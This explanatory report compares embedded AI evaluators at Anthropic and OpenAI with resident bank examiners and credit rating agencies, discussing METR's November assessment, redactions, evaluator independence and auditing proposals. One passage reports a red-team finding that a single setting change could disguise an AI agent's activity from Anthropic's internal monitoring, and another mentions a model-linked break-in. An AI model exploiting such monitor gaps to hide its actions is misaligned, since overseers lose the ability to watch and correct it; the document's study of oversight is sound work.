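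Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law. In less than half that time, between April and December 2026, AI models went from completing AISI's weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts to completing its hardest network in every attempt.

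## Bank examiners as the model for evaluators inside AI companies

No American law yet puts government evaluators inside AI companies, but some companies have begun to invite outside evaluators in. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked every leading AI company to host embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors who work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, though most of those supervisors' authority comes from the law, while embedded evaluators depend largely on the AI company's consent.

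### What resident examiners do

Resident examiners watch a large bank all year, not only when it takes a stress test. They work for a supervisor such as the Federal Reserve or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which is part of the US Treasury. They read the bank's internal reports, question its managers, go through loan files and check whether the bank has fixed earlier problems. Thomas Curry, then head of the OCC, told Congress in 2012 that the agency had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase.

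Federal law lets the OCC's examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Obstructing an examination is a crime. The examiners are public employees, so the bank cannot choose or dismiss them. The law also makes it harder for a bank to tempt them with a job. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that certain senior examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised.

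Supervisors rate most banks from 1 (best) to 5. The ratings are confidential, and even the bank is not allowed to publish its own, but a poor rating can raise what the bank pays for deposit insurance and stop it from buying other banks. If private criticism fails, the supervisor can order the bank to end an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its managers. Examiners' findings can therefore have an effect without the public seeing them. Secrecy also helps in banking because news of a bad finding could start a run.

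These powers help only if supervisors notice a problem and act on it. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved findings when it failed. At JPMorgan Chase, traders in London built up positions in early 2012 that eventually lost more than $6bn, and the 65 examiners did not stop them in time.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

METR had already tried working inside AI companies on a small scale. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the staff member found that changing a single setting could disguise an agent's activity and make the system much less likely to monitor it. METR thought the flaw would be very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. This is probably the best argument for embedding evaluators, since testing the finished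 model from outside would not have revealed the flaw.

That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or directly access some of the relevant data.

Amodei proposed a more permanent arrangement in which evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised similar access.

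On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and compared the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and a place to work. They can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

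METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions of sensitive information. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Its other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026): METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Four assessors bring more kinds of expertise than one would, but a problem outside all four scopes may go unexamined.

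| | Resident examiners at an American bank | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Law | Company's agreement | Company's agreement, with a set scope |
| Employer | Government agency | Nonprofit | Outside organizations |
| Findings | Confidential | Public, after redactions | Public, after redactions and possible delays |
| Power to order changes | Yes, through the agency | No | No |

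A bank examiner works in secret, but the examiner's agency sees all the evidence and can give orders based on it. METR has no such authority, so its main power is to tell the public what it has found. A redaction therefore weakens METR more than it would weaken an examiner.

### METR's November assessment

The first major test of the new terms was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

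METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would help outsiders judge whether the speed-up is likely to continue.

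The most important numbers that remain public come from an index that combines models' scores on many tests. On this index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

METR said the lower figure may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. A reader with only the public evidence could reasonably settle on 1.4, but METR saw more evidence and settled on about 2, so readers have to take part of its conclusion on trust.

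Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. A detailed account of how it speeds up its research could help other companies do the same, and METR's finding suggests that the pace is already a concern. But the information that would help a rival most is often also the best evidence of the risk, so even redactions made in good faith can remove what outsiders most need. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information, although the announced terms had called for narrow redactions.

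METR's one protection against misuse of the redactions was the right to say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether a conclusion depended on that evidence. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers at least know that they are missing most of the evidence, which they would not know if Anthropic had quietly edited the report.

The number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a company is. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's work on misalignment under older terms that let the company block publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report. METR had seen much more material in November, so there was far more to redact.

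The access revealed something outsiders could not have discovered. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. There it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

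Five days after METR published, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's report may have contributed, though Anthropic gave other reasons. METR could only publish the discrepancy, whereas a bank examiner who found a similar gap between private and public figures could have pressed the bank to correct it, and the agency could have used its powers if the bank refused.

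Bank examiners also handle secrets, which supervisors protect mainly by controlling who sees them. Supervisors keep most of their findings private. Charnock and colleagues describe how the ECB's inspectors work in a lockable room with read-only access to the bank's systems. An AI evaluator could protect secrets in the same way and give an unredacted report to a government agency. Without such an agency, outsiders have fewer ways to get the full evidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress use its legal power to demand it from Anthropic.

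### How independent METR is

The blogger SE Gyges attacked the banking comparison in September, a month before Anthropic announced its terms. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has.

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some AI company staff. The first objection, from Gyges, is that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

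METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it accepts free use of the company's models, which Gyges points out is worth money. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used this free access mostly to analyze data for the November assessment. Such analysis is expensive; the AI-assisted part of the work on the OpenAI break-in, for example, cost about $400,000.

Gyges also traces $10m of METR's funding to a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The program was funded by Coefficient Giving, a charity whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the donors expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. METR said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71m in six months, which makes it less dependent on any one $10m grant. The total doesn't show whether the other donors have ties to AI companies.

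In its November assessment, METR gave a higher estimate of the speed-up than Anthropic had given in public and questioned Anthropic's claim about its early warning threshold. If these ties controlled METR's conclusions, we would expect the assessment to flatter Anthropic.

There is better evidence of subtler pressure. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with such companies, and that this affected the terms it offered and some of its decisions. For example, it rarely contested redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions, and its candor deserves credit. Hiring staff with no friends at AI companies would not remove this pressure, because any evaluator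 who needs a company's permission has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the first two conditions. Operational independence is harder, since METR can't do this kind of assessment without Anthropic's systems and staff.

Gyges is right about the size of the staffing task but less right about the comparison with banks. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. JPMorgan Chase had about 260,000 employees in 2012, so the OCC had one on-site examiner for every 4,000 employees. Six METR staff at a company of 6,000 would be one for every 1,000.

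But AI agents do much of the work at an AI company, so evaluators can't judge their workload by counting employees. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood faced about 1.2 million message board entries and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Six people may miss a great deal even with a better ratio than the OCC's.

The hardest objection to answer is that access is revocable. A bank cannot restrict or replace examiners it dislikes, whereas no law requires Anthropic to keep giving METR access. Anthropic gave up its veto over individual reports, but it could still narrow METR's future access or choose another evaluator if METR published something damaging. Doing so would cause the company some embarrassment, which may be enough to stop it.

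METR has not asked anyone to treat it as a regulator. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not intended to claim that it was auditing anyone or providing meaningful oversight. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in a personal capacity that much of the talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. She therefore wants companies to publish the evidence so that others can examine it and develop standards.

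Her argument makes the November redactions look more serious. An investor can rely on a company's audited accounts without seeing every receipt, because accountants have largely agreed on what the auditor must check. If experts have no comparable agreement about AI risk, an evaluator's conclusion is harder to trust without the evidence behind it.

### Credit rating agencies before 2008

Credit rating agencies also depended on the companies they assessed. Before the 2008 crisis, banks combined thousands of mortgages into bonds and paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate how safe the bonds were. Many investors would buy only highly rated bonds, and capital rules let banks hold less equity against them. A bank that disliked one agency's likely rating could hire another.

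According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis, Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA, its top rating, in 2006. The agencies' dependence on the banks was part of the reason, but their models, like the one used to test Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, also failed to account for a severe national fall in house prices.

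Letting a bank choose among assessors can do harm even if every assessor is honest. Suppose each of three agencies has an independent 20% chance of wrongly giving a risky bond the top rating. If the bank must use one particular agency, the bond has a 20% chance of wrongly getting the top rating. If the bank can ask all three and publish only the best rating, that chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

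An important difference between METR and the rating agencies is that the agencies earned their income from the banks whose bonds they rated, while METR charges Anthropic nothing. But payment alone isn't decisive. The OCC gets most of its money from fees on the banks it supervises, but those fees are compulsory. Problems can still arise if a bank can change supervisors. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved its bank from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which Congress abolished after the crisis.

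AI companies have had even more freedom to choose what the public sees. In METR's pilot of early 2026, a company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, even after seeing an unfavorable draft. Anthropic's newer terms reduce this danger by removing its veto over METR's reports, but Anthropic still decides which evaluators to invite and how much each can publish.

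Some laws are beginning to limit that freedom. Illinois' SB 315 requires large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's requirements for safety frameworks. A company under such a law must accept some outside scrutiny, but it may still be able to replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one.

### Proposals for stronger auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked at METR, proposed a way to deal with this problem nine months before METR's team moved in. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, they call for auditors with secure access to private information to check AI companies' safety claims and practices, including how the companies use AI internally.

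To discourage companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms and public disclosure of financial relationships. They would also require staff to wait before moving between auditors and AI companies in either direction, and they recommend research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

A separate nonprofit, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, would supervise the auditors. Congress created that board in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The government would have the final say over the nonprofit's standards. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, so an auditor that softened its findings to please one client would risk losing the right to work for any other. The rating agencies faced much weaker discipline of this kind before 2008.

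Charnock and colleagues deal more directly with what happens after a bad finding. They recommend that evaluators work inside a company continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and the company would publish a plan for carrying out the recommendations it accepts. Evaluators could take serious unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Particularly serious concerns that remained unresolved would eventually go to the government.

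These steps would make a bad finding harder to ignore. But a board can still do nothing, and a government agency that receives a complaint needs legal power to act on it. Withdrawing an auditor's accreditation doesn't discipline the developer. The government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act draft would be closer to bank examiners, because the government's legal powers would back them.

Even an evaluator with an examiner's legal powers would face a technical limit. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and the top two are not yet feasible. At the lowest level, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.
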